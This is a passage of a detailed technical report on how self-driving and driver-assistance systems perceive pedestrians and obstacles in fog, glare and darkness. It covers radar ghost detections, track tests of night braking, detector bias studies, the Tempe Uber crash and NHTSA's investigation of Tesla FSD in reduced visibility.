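Radar can falsely detect a second car beyond a guardrail when its waves bounce off the guardrail to a real car and back, because this path is longer than the direct one. *Stereo 4D Radar for 3D Object Detection* (2026) lists such ghost detections among the main problems of 4D radar, along with strong unwanted echoes from the road surface, guardrails and nearby vehicles.

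The Doppler shift gives only the speed towards or away from the sensor. A pedestrian crossing directly in front of the car has almost no such speed relative to the road, so the Doppler shift barely distinguishes the pedestrian from a stationary object such as a lamp post. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *4D Radar Perception Algorithms for Autonomous Driving*, also warn that radars differ so much in their antennas and processing that a network may learn the quirks of one radar and do worse with another.

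Most of the K-Radar results are for cars, which reflect radar well. The dataset also has labels for pedestrians and cyclists, but the comparisons of radar and LiDAR do not cover them, so it is unclear how much radar would help detect them in fog.

### The case for cameras alone

Some engineers conclude that a car is better off with only cameras. Tesla, which removed radar from its cars, is the best-known example. One of their arguments is that when the radar detects an obstacle and the camera doesn't, the software has to choose which sensor to follow. Following the radar makes the car brake for bridges and for obstacles that don't exist, but the radar is pointless if the software follows the camera instead. The results from Seeing Through Fog partly support this argument, since simple fusion did worse in dense fog than the camera alone.

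In the same experiment, the fusion network with entropy weighting did better than the camera, which is the best reply to this objection. Disagreement between sensors is also useful because it means that at least one of them is wrong, so the car can slow down while it collects more data. Several cameras may not provide this warning, because fog can make them all miss the same obstacle.

Radar is comparatively cheap, so cost is a stronger argument against LiDAR. But a camera and a radar may not be enough. In tests by Park and colleagues, the camera–radar detector CRN scored 41.5 in bird's-eye view on K-Radar, and adding LiDAR raised this to 66.4. The test was somewhat unfair to radar, because CRN cannot use height and Park and colleagues had to discard the radar's height data.

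According to the argument from data, only cameras are cheap enough to put in millions of cars, which then record rare situations that a few research vehicles would never meet. Bijelic and colleagues cite an estimate that thick fog occurs during 0.01% of typical driving in North America. A million cars driving for an hour a day would still record 100 hours of it daily, far more than any research dataset contains. The experiments on ACDC showed that such recordings can be valuable even without labels. However, they cannot include anything that fog or mud hid from the camera.

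Defenders of cameras can argue that people also drive by sight and slow down when they cannot see far. With a second's delay and firm braking, a car stops within about 28 metres from 50 km/h but needs about 83 metres from 100 km/h. In fog with 50 metres of visibility, a camera-only car could be reasonably safe at the lower speed, provided that it estimates the visibility correctly. Radar would mainly allow it to drive faster, or provide a backup for detecting obstacles when that estimate is wrong. For a car without a driver to take over, the backup seems worth the price of a radar, as long as the fusion network has learned when each sensor is unreliable.

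## Braking for pedestrians in the dark, and who is detected less well

Three quarters of fatal pedestrian crashes in the United States happen at night. On BDD100K, a detector trained on daytime images lost over a quarter of its AP on nighttime images, but that drop does not show how often a car would fail to brake. Crash records and track tests measure this more directly because they cover the whole system, from the headlights to the brakes.

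### Too few photons

Light reaches a camera's chip as separate photons, and their number varies at random. A pixel that collects N photons on average has a random error of about √N. With 10,000 photons the error is 100, or 1% of the signal. With 100 photons it is 10, or 10%. If a pedestrian's coat is 10% darker than the wall behind it, the difference is ten times the noise at 10,000 photons but no larger than the noise at 100. Brightening the image afterwards doesn't help, because it amplifies the noise as well. A network can average over neighbouring pixels, but this erases detail, and a distant pedestrian covers few pixels.

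A longer exposure collects more light but blurs the image. If a car is turning at 20 degrees per second, an exposure of a thirtieth of a second blurs a pedestrian 30 metres away by about 35 centimetres, which is most of the width of a body.

On an unlit road, nearly all the light comes from the car itself. The headlight beam spreads out, so a pedestrian 60 metres away receives about a quarter as much light as one at 30 metres. The more distant pedestrian also covers a quarter as many pixels, so the camera receives about a sixteenth as much light from them in total. Low beams point downwards to avoid dazzling other drivers, so they light the legs better than the chest and head. Black clothing reflects only a few percent of this light and may look the same as the dark background. Light from oncoming headlights also scatters inside the lens and reduces contrast in the dark parts of the image.

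### Stopping within the low beams

Suppose a camera can recognise a pedestrian in dark clothing at 50 metres on low beams. The real distance varies widely with the headlights, the clothing and the network. If the car needs one second to confirm the detection and build up brake pressure, and then slows by 7 metres per second every second, its stopping distance at speed v (in metres per second) is

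distance = v × 1 + v² / (2 × 7)

| Speed | Stopping distance | Speed when the car reaches the pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 28 m | stops in time |
| 70 km/h | 46 m | stops in time |
| 80 km/h | 58 m | 37 km/h |
| 100 km/h | 83 m | 77 km/h |

The highest safe speed is 73 km/h. Halving the delay would raise it to 83 km/h, while a detection distance of 30 metres would lower it to 53 km/h. A car on a fast, unlit road can therefore hit a pedestrian even if its detector works as well as the light allows.

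### What the crash records show

*Effects of automatic emergency braking systems on pedestrian crash risk* (Cicchino, 2022), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American insurers, compared cars with and without automatic braking for pedestrians. Cicchino chose models on which the system was an optional extra, so the two groups were otherwise the same cars. She analysed nearly 1,500 police-reported crashes involving cars from model years 2017 to 2020, and adjusted for headlight quality and the drivers' age and sex, among other factors. Cars with the system had 27% fewer pedestrian crashes per insured year.

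Insurance records don't show how far each car drives in the dark, so Cicchino also used a second method. It compares the number of pedestrian crashes with the number of crashes of a type that the system cannot affect. For example, if cars with the system had 34 pedestrian crashes for every 1,000 crashes of the other type, and cars without it had 50, the system would have lowered the odds by 32%. IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* (2022) gives the results for nearly 650 crashes with detailed records:

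| Conditions | Change in the odds of a pedestrian crash |
|---|---|
| Daylight | −32% |
| Dawn, dusk or night, with street lighting | −33% |
| Night, without street lighting | no difference |
| Speed limit of 25 mph (40 km/h) or less | −32% |
| Speed limit of 30–35 mph (48–56 km/h) | −34% |
| Speed limit of 50 mph (80 km/h) or more | no reduction |
| Car turning | no reduction |

The systems worked as well under street lamps as in daylight, so the problem seems to be a lack of light rather than night itself. But traffic also tends to be faster on unlit roads, and these results do not separate the effect of darkness from that of speed. Only some of the 650 crashes in the sample happened on unlit roads, so the analysis could have missed a modest benefit there.

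### Night tests on a track

IIHS also tested eight small SUVs on a dark track. Apart from a Volkswagen Taos that used only radar, the cars typically fell from the highest rating, "superior", in daylight to "advanced" on high beams and "basic" on low beams. The Taos did as well in the dark as in daylight, but its daylight result was the worst of the eight. The two best cars at night combined a camera with radar, but three others with the same combination did no better than the two with only cameras. Good headlights did not guarantee a good result either, since a Toyota C-HR with poor headlights beat all the other cars on low beams.

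When IIHS introduced official night ratings in August 2022, four of the first 23 vehicles earned the top rating and more than half earned "basic" or no credit, according to CollisionWeek's *IIHS Finds Few Vehicles Excel in New Nighttime Pedestrian Autobrake Test* (2022). The vehicles that earned no credit hardly slowed before hitting the dummy in several tests, on both low and high beams.

Kidd and Spivey (2025), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, tested whether brighter clothing and street lighting improve braking. They drove three 2023 SUVs at 40 km/h towards an adult mannequin on a crosswalk, with average lighting of 0, 10 or 20 lux. US guidance recommends 20 lux for crosswalks. The mannequin wore black, white, black with a reflective running jacket, or black with reflective strips on the limbs and joints. Earlier research had shown that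 such strips help human drivers, who recognise a person from the way the strips move.

The cars hit the mannequin in 59% of 167 trials, but the differences between them were enormous. The Subaru Forester hit it in 2% of its trials, the Honda CR-V in 84% and the Mazda CX-5 in 88%. The table gives the average reduction in speed before impact for the two weaker systems:

| Mannequin and lighting | Honda CR-V | Mazda CX-5 |
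|---|---|---|
| Black clothing, low beams, no street lighting | 0% | 30% |
| Black clothing, high beams, no street lighting | 40% | 68% |
| Reflective jacket, low beams, no street lighting | 0% | 53% |
| Reflective strips, low beams, any lighting | 0% | 0% |

High beams helped both cars, so switching to them automatically whenever the road ahead is clear could be a cheap improvement. Street lighting of 20 lux raised the Mazda's figure for black clothing to 84%, but it made little difference when the mannequin wore white.

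The result for reflective strips is the most worrying, because road workers and emergency crews wear similar ones. The Mazda braked for a mannequin in plain black but not for the same mannequin with strips. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the strips break up the human outline that the software looks for. If so, a system that measures distance with two cameras might do better, since it can detect an obstacle without recognising a person, and this would fit the Forester's results. The 2019 Forester in the earlier tests had cameras and no radar. If the 2023 model is the same, the best of the three systems was the only one without radar.

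Kidd and Spivey left open whether strips on bright work clothing cause the same failure. Tests by the American Automobile Association (AAA) later in 2025 suggest that they do for some cars. The cars drove at 25 mph (40 km/h) toward an adult dummy crossing their path at a right angle. AAA's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025) reports that high-visibility clothing did no harm by day, but its effect at night ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection.

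AAA also found that the cars avoided the dummy in 60% of night tests, up from 0% in similar tests in 2019. Night braking has clearly improved, but the 60% is not an estimate for new cars in general, because AAA tested only four vehicles and their results differed widely (WTOP, *Technology in newer cars is making it a lot safer on the roads*, 2025).

### FMVSS 127

In their *Petition for Rulemaking* (March 2022), IIHS and its sister organisation HLDI, which studies insurance losses, asked the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, to require braking for pedestrians in all light conditions. In May 2024, NHTSA issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, which requires automatic emergency braking, including for pedestrians, and collision warnings on all new cars and light trucks from September 2029.

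The night tests use both low and high beams, and the car must not touch the mannequin. The top test speed is 60 km/h for an adult crossing from the right, 55 km/h for one standing in the car's path and 65 km/h for one walking along it. The child mannequin, which runs out from behind parked cars, appears only in a daylight test.

Carmakers object mainly to the ban on any contact. Their trade association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, argues that available technology cannot reliably meet it, and that cars would brake earlier than drivers expect and be hit from behind. The crossing test shows why this concern is serious. With a half-second delay and braking at 9 m/s² on a dry track, a car needs 24 metres to stop from 60 km/h, well within the range of most low beams. Without braking, it would cover that distance in 1.4 seconds, during which a pedestrian walking at 5 km/h would cover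 2 metres. To avoid someone heading for the middle of its path, the car therefore has to react while the person is still about a metre outside the path, and many people at that point will stop at the kerb.

This objection supports better prediction, but not necessarily a weaker standard. A system could brake gently at first and brake hard only if the pedestrian keeps walking, although at 60 km/h there is little time for that. The objection is also weaker when the pedestrian is already standing in the road.

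The association asked NHTSA to reconsider and then challenged the standard in court. In November 2024, NHTSA clarified the rules on warning signals and corrected an error in the test with the obstructed pedestrian, but denied the other requests, in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024). In March 2026, the Department of Transportation told the court that it was preparing a proposal to move carmakers' deadline from September 2029 to 2031, according to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, an analysis by the law firm Nelson Mullins. The lawsuit is on hold in the meantime, and the 2029 deadline remains in force unless NHTSA adopts the change.

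NHTSA had a separate plan to include pedestrian braking in the government's five-star safety ratings from the 2026 model year. Shepardson (2025) reports that the agency also postponed this plan, to the 2027 model year, after carmakers complained that it had not published all the test procedures.

### The Tempe crash was not mainly about darkness

In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving test car. She wore dark clothing and crossed away from a crosswalk, so the crash may look like a failure to detect someone in the dark.

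The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found, however, that the car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and its LiDAR soon after. Neither sensor needs daylight. At 44 mph (71 km/h), the car was about 110 metres away when the radar detected her, and it could have stopped in 47 metres under the assumptions of the table above.

The software failed to identify her or predict her path correctly. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (Pathiraja, Liu and Senanayake, 2024) quotes an account in which the system classified her as an unknown object, then as a vehicle and then as a bicycle, with a different expected path each time. According to the NTSB, the software discarded her earlier positions whenever the class changed, and with them the evidence that she was moving steadily into the car's lane. It also was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

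Uber's system recognised the danger only 1.2 seconds before impact, and then held back braking for a full second because Uber's engineers wanted to avoid braking for false alarms. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's built-in emergency braking whenever its own system was driving. The safety driver was looking at her phone, and the NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause.

Darkness may have made the camera less useful, but a better night camera would not have fixed the tracking or the delayed braking. Pathiraja and colleagues blame the object detector for the crash, but it is only part of the explanation. The detector's AP would not have revealed the tracking problem.

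### Thermal cameras

A thermal camera records the infrared radiation that objects emit because of their temperature, at wavelengths of around 10 micrometres. A person is usually warmer than the road at night and stands out without headlights, whatever the colour of their coat. Oncoming headlights do not dazzle the camera. It could detect pedestrians well beyond the reach of low beams, which matters most on the fast, unlit roads where current systems seem to do little.

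Thermal images have a lower resolution than those from an ordinary camera and do not show lane markings or the colour of traffic lights, so a thermal camera can only supplement an ordinary one. Thick clothing hides much of a person's heat, and the contrast shrinks on a hot evening when the road is about as warm as skin. Windscreen glass blocks thermal wavelengths, so the camera has to be mounted outside, where it gets dirty.

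### Skin tone

A system that works well on average may still miss some groups more often. Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019) tested this for skin tone on BDD100K in *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*. Paid annotators used a dermatologists' scale to sort people in the training images into a lighter and a darker group, and the research team labelled the validation images. In an early trial, even the same annotator labelled the same small image differently on different occasions. The team therefore kept only people whose bounding boxes covered at least 10,000 pixels, which left 387 lighter-skinned and 100 darker-skinned people for the test.

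These are the average scores of eight detectors trained on COCO:

| Minimum IoU for a match | Lighter skin | Darker skin | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 92.0 | 91.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 67.1 | 55.9 | 11.2 |
| Average from 0.5 to 0.95 | 59.2 | 54.6 | 4.6 |

The detectors found both groups about equally well but drew less accurate boxes around darker-skinned people. This difference matters little for braking. If a pedestrian's box is 50 pixels wide and the detector shifts it sideways by 10 pixels, the IoU is 40/60, or 0.67. This fails the stricter rule, although the error is only about 10 centimetres on a person half a metre wide.

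The sample is also too small to establish the gap. The team estimates that the AP for darker-skinned people could be off by 17 points, and that confirming a true gap of 5 points would take 12,000 lighter-skinned and 4,000 darker-skinned people. All eight detectors showed a gap on the averaged score, but they were all tested on the same 100 people, so their agreement is weak evidence.

Wilson and colleagues also checked whether partial occlusion or time of day explained the gap. When they removed partly hidden people, the gap at the stricter threshold grew slightly, to 12.5 points. At night the gap reversed, with an AP of 50.8 for darker-skinned people and 43.3 for lighter-skinned people. But the night images included only 15 darker-skinned people, so the study provides almost no evidence about how skin tone affects detection in the dark.

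Giving errors on darker-skinned people three times the weight during training raised AP for this group at the stricter threshold from 53.5 to 58.3. AP for lighter-skinned people also rose, from 59.8 to 63.4, so the gap narrowed only a little.

### A finding that disappeared

Li, Sarro and colleagues (2023), in *Unveiling the Blind Spots*, measured the share of pedestrians that a detector misses, which is a more useful measure for safety. They tested eight detectors on 8,311 images from four datasets. They labelled the pedestrians' age and sex themselves and used skin-tone labels from Wilson and colleagues. They counted a box as correct if its IoU was above 0.5.

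The paper has gone through several versions and titles, and was eventually published as *Bias behind the Wheel*. One of its main findings changed completely along the way. The table gives the differences in miss rate, in percentage points:

| Groups compared | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Children and adults | 19.7 | 20.1 |
| Women and men | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Darker and lighter skin | 7.5 | 0.4 |

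Two of the eight detectors, YOLOX and RetinaNet, accounted for nearly all of the original skin-tone gap. YOLOX missed 39% of darker-skinned people and 8% of lighter-skinned people. The average gap for the other six detectors was 0.2 percentage points. In later results, YOLOX's miss rates for the two groups differed by at most 2.4 points at any level of image contrast. The number of labelled people had not changed, so the original figures probably came from an error in running or scoring the two detectors.

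The revised result agrees with Wilson and colleagues, who also found almost no gap at an IoU of 0.5. But the original finding still appears in King's College London's press release *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker skinned pedestrians say scientists*, and Pathiraja and colleagues cite it. The evidence so far does not show that detectors miss darker-skinned pedestrians more often, but it does not rule out a difference at night or at a distance, because the labels cover only people large enough in the image for an annotator to judge their skin tone.

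### Children, and women at night

The finding about children still held in the revised version. In the first version, the eight detectors missed 47% of children and 27% of adults on average, and each one missed children significantly more often. Repeating the comparison with fewer adults hardly changed the gap, so the small number of children in the data does not explain it.

Size probably explains much of the detection gap between children and adults. Li and colleagues found that children have smaller bounding boxes than adults, and that the pedestrians detectors miss have smaller boxes than those they detect. A child 1.2 metres tall at 30 metres has the same height in the image as a 1.8-metre adult at 45 metres. Testing whether anything besides size matters would require comparing children and adults of equal height in the image. Sudhakar and colleagues' *ICON²* (2023) proposes controlling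 for object size, occlusion and time of day before attributing a gap to bias.

The car detects a child later than an adult but needs the same distance to stop, so the child is at greater risk whatever the cause of the late detection. The remedy depends on the cause. A higher-resolution camera would help if children are detected later because they are smaller, and more training images of children would help if the network does not recognise their proportions or movements.

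In the revised version, the gap in miss rate between children and adults grows from 22.5 points by day to 25.5 at night. That increase could easily be chance. The dataset that supplies most of the night images has only 68 labelled children, so their miss rate has a margin of error of about 11 points.

The difference between women and men appears only at night. In the first version, the detectors missed 20% of both by day, but 40% of women and 37% of men at night. All eight detectors missed women more often at night, and the difference was statistically significant for six. The revised version also reports that low light makes the gap larger. Women are shorter on average, and their clothing may differ in colour or outline, but the study did not control for either.

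The two annotators largely agreed on age and sex, with agreement of 0.80 to 0.93 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But both judged by appearance, so they could make the same error, such as mistaking a short adult for a child. They labelled only pedestrians who were at least 50 pixels tall and barely hidden, so the real miss rates are probably higher for everyone.

A simulator avoids some of these problems because it can change one attribute and keep the rest of the scene the same. Pathiraja and colleagues placed ten types of pedestrian in CARLA and varied the fog and darkness. They found that the detector DETR performed differently by skin tone and body size, but the differences depended on the mix of people in the scene, the severity of the weather and the distance to the car. Simulated skin and clothing may also reflect light differently from real skin and clothing.

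### Research detectors and real cars

None of these studies tested the software in a production car. Carmakers do not publish their networks or training data, as Georgia Tech noted in response to criticism of the 2019 study. The research detectors vary so much that their average is a poor guide to any particular car. In the first version of the paper by Li and colleagues, PRNet missed 73% of adults at night, while Cascade R-CNN missed 11%. The study also did not count false alarms, and a detector can miss fewer people by reporting more boxes.

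A production system also tracks people over many frames and may have radar, which does not depend on skin tone or the colour of clothing. This could shrink the differences, but it might not, because a child reflects radar more weakly than an adult and also appears smaller in the image. Regulators could find out without access to the software by running the existing night tests with a child mannequin and with different clothing.

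The best evidence that real cars detect some pedestrians less well than others concerns clothing. In tests by Kidd and Spivey, reflective strips kept two of three cars from detecting the mannequin, a far larger effect than any of the demographic differences.

There is much less evidence on wheelchair users and cyclists. Li and colleagues did not label disability because they considered it too hard to identify reliably in images from a car. The nuScenes dataset has a separate label for people in wheelchairs, but its detection benchmark leaves the class out, so a detector's published score does not show whether it can find them. Most datasets do have a class for cyclists, but the Tempe crash shows that separate classes for pedestrians and bicycles may not be enough for a person walking with a bicycle.

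## The US investigation of Tesla crashes in glare, fog and dust

Track tests show whether a car brakes for a pedestrian, but not whether it warns the driver when its cameras can no longer see the road properly. The US regulator NHTSA has been investigating since October 2024 whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) gives such warnings. Despite its name, FSD is a level 2 driver-assistance system. It uses only cameras to steer, brake and follow a route, and the driver has to supervise it the whole time.

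### From four crashes to nine

A 2021 order requires carmakers to report certain crashes involving driver assistance to NHTSA. In four of the reported crashes, a Tesla crashed with FSD engaged after driving into sun glare, fog or airborne dust, and one of these crashes killed a pedestrian. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, because of these four crashes (*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2024).

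NHTSA closed that evaluation in March 2026 (*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2026). By then the count had risen to nine, with seven from crash or media reports and two from Tesla. On the same day, NHTSA opened an engineering analysis under the same title, EA26002, which is normally the last step before the agency closes a case or seeks a recall.

| | October 2024 | March 2026 |
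|---|---|---|
| Vehicles (estimate) | 2,410,002 | 3,203,754 |
| Crashes | 4 | 9 |
| Crashes with injuries | 1 | 2 |
| People injured | 1 | 1 |
| Fatal crashes | 1 | 1 |
| People killed | 1 | 1 |

The 2026 figure for vehicles includes two more model years, so the increase does not mean that the problem has spread.

The injury figures for 2026 are inconsistent because they list two injury crashes but only one injury. The agency probably also counted the fatal crash as an injury crash, which it had not done in 2024. Just Auto, a trade publication, repeats Reuters' count of one fatal crash and two injury crashes, but the tables better support one death and one injury.

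The case depends heavily on Tesla's own records because none of the evidence comes from owners' complaints. NHTSA's *Opening Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2026), which would list such complaints, contains no entries. Tesla told the agency that limitations in its data and labels kept it from uniformly identifying crashes that occurred with FSD engaged. NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting during parts of the period.

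### Failing to see and failing to warn

NHTSA has narrowed the defect it alleges. In October 2024, the alleged defect was a failure to react appropriately to reduced visibility. Three weeks later, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024) described it as a failure to fully detect such conditions or respond to them appropriately. Since March 2026, NHTSA has alleged that FSD's degradation detection system fails, in reduced visibility, "to detect a degraded state and to warn the driver appropriately".

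A degradation detection system is software that checks whether the cameras still deliver usable data. The alleged defect is a failure to warn the driver in time when they don't. It is present if glare blinds the cameras on an empty road and no warning appears, even though nothing happens, but absent if FSD fails to detect a stopped car in fog after warning the driver early enough to brake.

The faster a car is going, the earlier its driver needs a warning. Suppose a driver needs 2.5 seconds to look up, understand the situation and start braking, and the car then slows by 7 metres per second every second. From 100 km/h, the car travels 69 metres before braking starts and another 55 metres before it stops. The warning therefore has to come about 4.5 seconds before the car would reach the obstacle at its original speed.

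In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, FSD did not detect the conditions that impaired its cameras, or it gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed further similar crashes, and in each of these FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* presents this failure to track vehicles as a finding about the crashes in general, but the agency's wording seems to apply it only to the additional ones. In the fatal crash, the car hit a pedestrian.

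The software could warn the driver when a car it is tracking disappears without having turned off or changed lanes, since this is a sign that something is wrong with the cameras' view. This would not help with a vehicle that the software never detected, because an empty foggy road and a foggy road with a hidden car can produce almost the same image.

An attentive driver who notices fog or a low sun without any warning still cannot see how well the software is working. With the sun visor down, the road may look clear to the driver while glare obscures the cameras' view, so the driver may see no reason to take over. NHTSA writes in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that FSD was impaired or that they had to intervene.

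### The switch to cameras and the later update

Tesla began dropping radar in mid-2021 and developed the degradation detection system as part of that change. Its engineers reportedly warned chief executive Elon Musk that rain or sun could blind the cameras and cause crashes, according to Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026). Musk responded to such concerns in messages to the site's editor, arguing that ordinary radar adds more noise than information, so cameras alone are safer. He conceded that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better still, but said that no such radar existed. Radars that also measure elevation are now available, which weakens this argument, although evidence from K-Radar shows that they are still coarse.

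The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the degradation detection system the next day. NHTSA does not say that the report prompted the update, though the dates suggest a connection.

Tesla concluded that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time. This is a weaker claim than saying it would have prevented them, since an earlier warning helps only if the driver reacts. It also implies that the update would probably have made no difference in the other six. In March 2026, the agency still did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it, but its concern covers the system both before and after the update.

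### Tesla's defence

Tesla mainly argues that the driver is responsible. According to *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self driving tech*, a news report reposted by FIPA, the company has told regulators and courts that it repeatedly informs drivers that FSD cannot drive the car by itself. Topka, the director of NHTSA's defects office, acknowledged in a 2025 email to Tesla that its manuals require drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and stay attentive.

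She also asked how Tesla reconciled this with its public statements. NHTSA's July 2026 request quotes 15 of them. In one, Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". In another, Musk wrote that it "can operate in all conditions", in reply to a post saying it struggles in fog, rain and direct sunlight. When asked whether a driver could text while using one version, he answered yes, depending on the surrounding traffic.

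The driver's responsibility to supervise is a reasonable answer to the complaint that FSD cannot see through fog, because no manufacturer promises that a level 2 system will handle everything. It is a weaker answer to the current allegation, because a driver who has to step in when the system reaches its limits needs some way of knowing when that happens.

Most of Tesla's technical case is secret. Tesla asked the agency in its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024) to keep the marked parts of its first answers confidential permanently, because competitors could use them to improve their own products. A later answer has no public version, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025). Outsiders therefore cannot check how Tesla arrived at its estimate of three crashes out of nine.

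### Counting photons in glare

On an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla said it had made a breakthrough called "direct photon-counting", which, in the words of NHTSA, "eliminates the degradation" that glare causes. The name suggests that the network receives the raw amount of light each pixel records, before a processor compresses the range of brightness into an ordinary image.

Such a method could help in glare. Suppose a pedestrian's coat sends 1,000 photons to a pixel and the wall behind it sends 1,100. Light from a low sun scatters inside the lens and adds 20,000 photons to both, so the pixels record 21,000 and 21,100. If the processor divides a range of 0 to 30,000 into 256 steps, each step covers about 117 photons, and the coat and the wall may get the same value even though their raw counts differ by 100.

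However, the scattered light also adds noise. The random error grows from about 32 photons to 145, which is more than the difference of 100 between coat and wall. Averaging over 100 pixels reduces the error to about 15, so a nearby pedestrian would still stand out. A distant pedestrian may cover only ten pixels, which leaves an error of 46 and makes the difference hard to distinguish from noise. Once a pixel reaches its maximum, it records no more light, and software cannot recover what is missing. The method can therefore reduce the effect of glare, but "eliminates" is probably too strong. It should help less in fog and dust, which remove much of the light from the object itself.

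By July 2026, NHTSA was still asking Tesla for basic facts about photon counting, including a technical description, the cars and software versions that use it, and test results in reduced visibility. It also asked Tesla to assess whether the method would have improved detection in each crash.

### What the regulator asked in July 2026

In one of the request's 24 numbered items, the agency asks Tesla for the maximum distance at which FSD can detect an object, and the maximum at which it can classify one, in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. Tesla must also state the visibility or fog density for each figure where it knows them. The agency could use these distances to work out the highest speed at which FSD can still stop in time in each condition, which it could not do from average precision.

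Another item requires Tesla to report how long each stage of the warning takes: from an obscured area first coming into view to the system recognising it, from recognition to the decision to stay engaged or hand over, from recognition to the alert, and from the alert to disengagement. If recognising the fog and alerting the driver took three seconds in total, a car at 100 km/h would travel 83 metres in that time. It would need about 210 metres to stop, including those 83 metres, the driver's reaction and the braking. The agency also wants to know which conditions the system cannot recognise at all.

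Several items concern the balance between missed and false warnings. Suppose the cameras are degraded during 1 in 1,000 minutes of driving, and the software detects 95% of these minutes but raises a false alarm in 1% of the others. In 100,000 minutes, it gives 95 correct warnings and 999 false ones, so 91% of its warnings are false and drivers will soon ignore them. A stricter threshold would produce fewer false alarms but miss more degraded minutes. NHTSA asked for the number of correct and false detections, and for the trade-offs in every change made since April 2023 to reduce false alarms and unnecessary braking.

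False alarms might also explain why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime in 2024. A quieter alert annoys drivers less, but a driver looking out of the side window may not notice it. The agency asked Tesla for its reasons and for any tests of how the change affected drivers' reactions.

The item that attracted the most attention concerns an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the company had submitted earlier in the investigation. NHTSA considers it relevant to changes in the degradation detection system and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras, and asked for related emails, test records and safety assessments. The document's contents are not public. Electrek thinks it almost certainly shows that radar catches situations that cameras miss, but this is a guess from the title, and the document might equally describe a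 few individual incidents.

A footnote narrows the whole investigation by defining "reduced visibility" as conditions that the car cannot clear. According to the footnote, wipers and headlights may be able to clear "general rain and darkness". The investigation therefore largely leaves out night, the condition in which camera networks lose the most accuracy in most studies. However, headlights only partly overcome darkness, since IIHS found no benefit from pedestrian braking on unlit roads, and wipers do not reach the side and rear cameras. Also according to the footnote, exposure compensation may deal with light shining into the camera, although glare is one of the conditions under investigation.

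### What nine crashes can show

The nine crashes are good evidence that FSD can fail to detect its own impairment in fairly common conditions, and the repeated late warnings make a one-off failure an unlikely explanation. The crashes do not show how often this happens. If FSD had driven a billion miles in the period, and 2% of them were in glare, fog or dust, nine crashes would mean one for every 2.2 million miles in those conditions. If the share was 0.2%, it would be one for every 220,000.

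The July request covers mileage by month, model and driving mode but not by visibility, so it does not establish how far the cars drove in poor visibility. Tesla could not rely on its degradation detection system alone to estimate that distance, because the system would leave out conditions it failed to recognise. Weather records and the position of the sun would be a better basis for the estimate.

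Even with perfect mileage data, the rate would be imprecise, because nine observed crashes are compatible with an expected number between about 4 and 17 if chance alone determines the count. Any under-reporting would mean the true figure is higher. *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) counts 236 crashes involving Tesla's driver-assistance systems in July 2026, four of them fatal. The much smaller count of nine does not show that poor visibility is rarely a factor. NHTSA has looked at more reports than it has counted. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025) covers data on 22 incidents, and the engineering analysis will examine six recent ones that may be related.

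The crashes are even weaker evidence on whether cars with only cameras are more dangerous than cars that also have radar. That comparison would require crash rates for similar cars with radar, in the same conditions and with equally attentive drivers. Tesla's own tests might come closest, because the company used both designs. NHTSA asked for its validation results in reduced visibility from before and after the switch to cameras alone, though the software will have changed along with the sensors. Radar would plausibly have detected some of the vehicles that the cameras lost in fog or dust, but a car can detect an obstacle and still hit it, as in the Tempe crash.

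The agency can find a defect without settling the argument about radar. A camera-only car could meet the demand for timely warnings if it detected early enough that its cameras were impaired, and a car with radar could still warn the driver too late.

### Where the case stands

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave the company until 23 September for eight of the 24 answers, including those on photon counting, "Radar Saves Us" and the details of the crashes. By early December 2026, no public version of these answers had appeared, and the agency had announced neither a recall nor the end of the investigation. Electrek notes that the agency usually completes an engineering analysis within 18 months, which would mean by September 2027.

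NHTSA might continue investigating after a recall. An earlier engineering analysis of Autopilot, Tesla's simpler driver-assistance system, led to a recall in December 2023. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) shows that within five months the agency had opened a new investigation into whether the remedy worked.

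## Weather limits and safety validation under ISO 21448

A car can hit a pedestrian in fog even if every camera and processor in it works as designed. ISO 26262, the older safety standard for vehicle electronics, deals with faults such as a broken wire, so it does not cover such a crash. ISO 21448, published in 2022 to fill this gap, covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which means freedom from unreasonable risk caused by functional insufficiencies, including risk from foreseeable misuse.

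### A pedestrian in fog

Suppose a driverless car is travelling at 70 km/h in fog with 100 metres of visibility, and a pedestrian in a grey coat steps onto the road 45 metres ahead. At that distance, the fog leaves only about a quarter of the pedestrian's contrast. The detector's confidence stays below the threshold, so the car does not brake until it is much closer.

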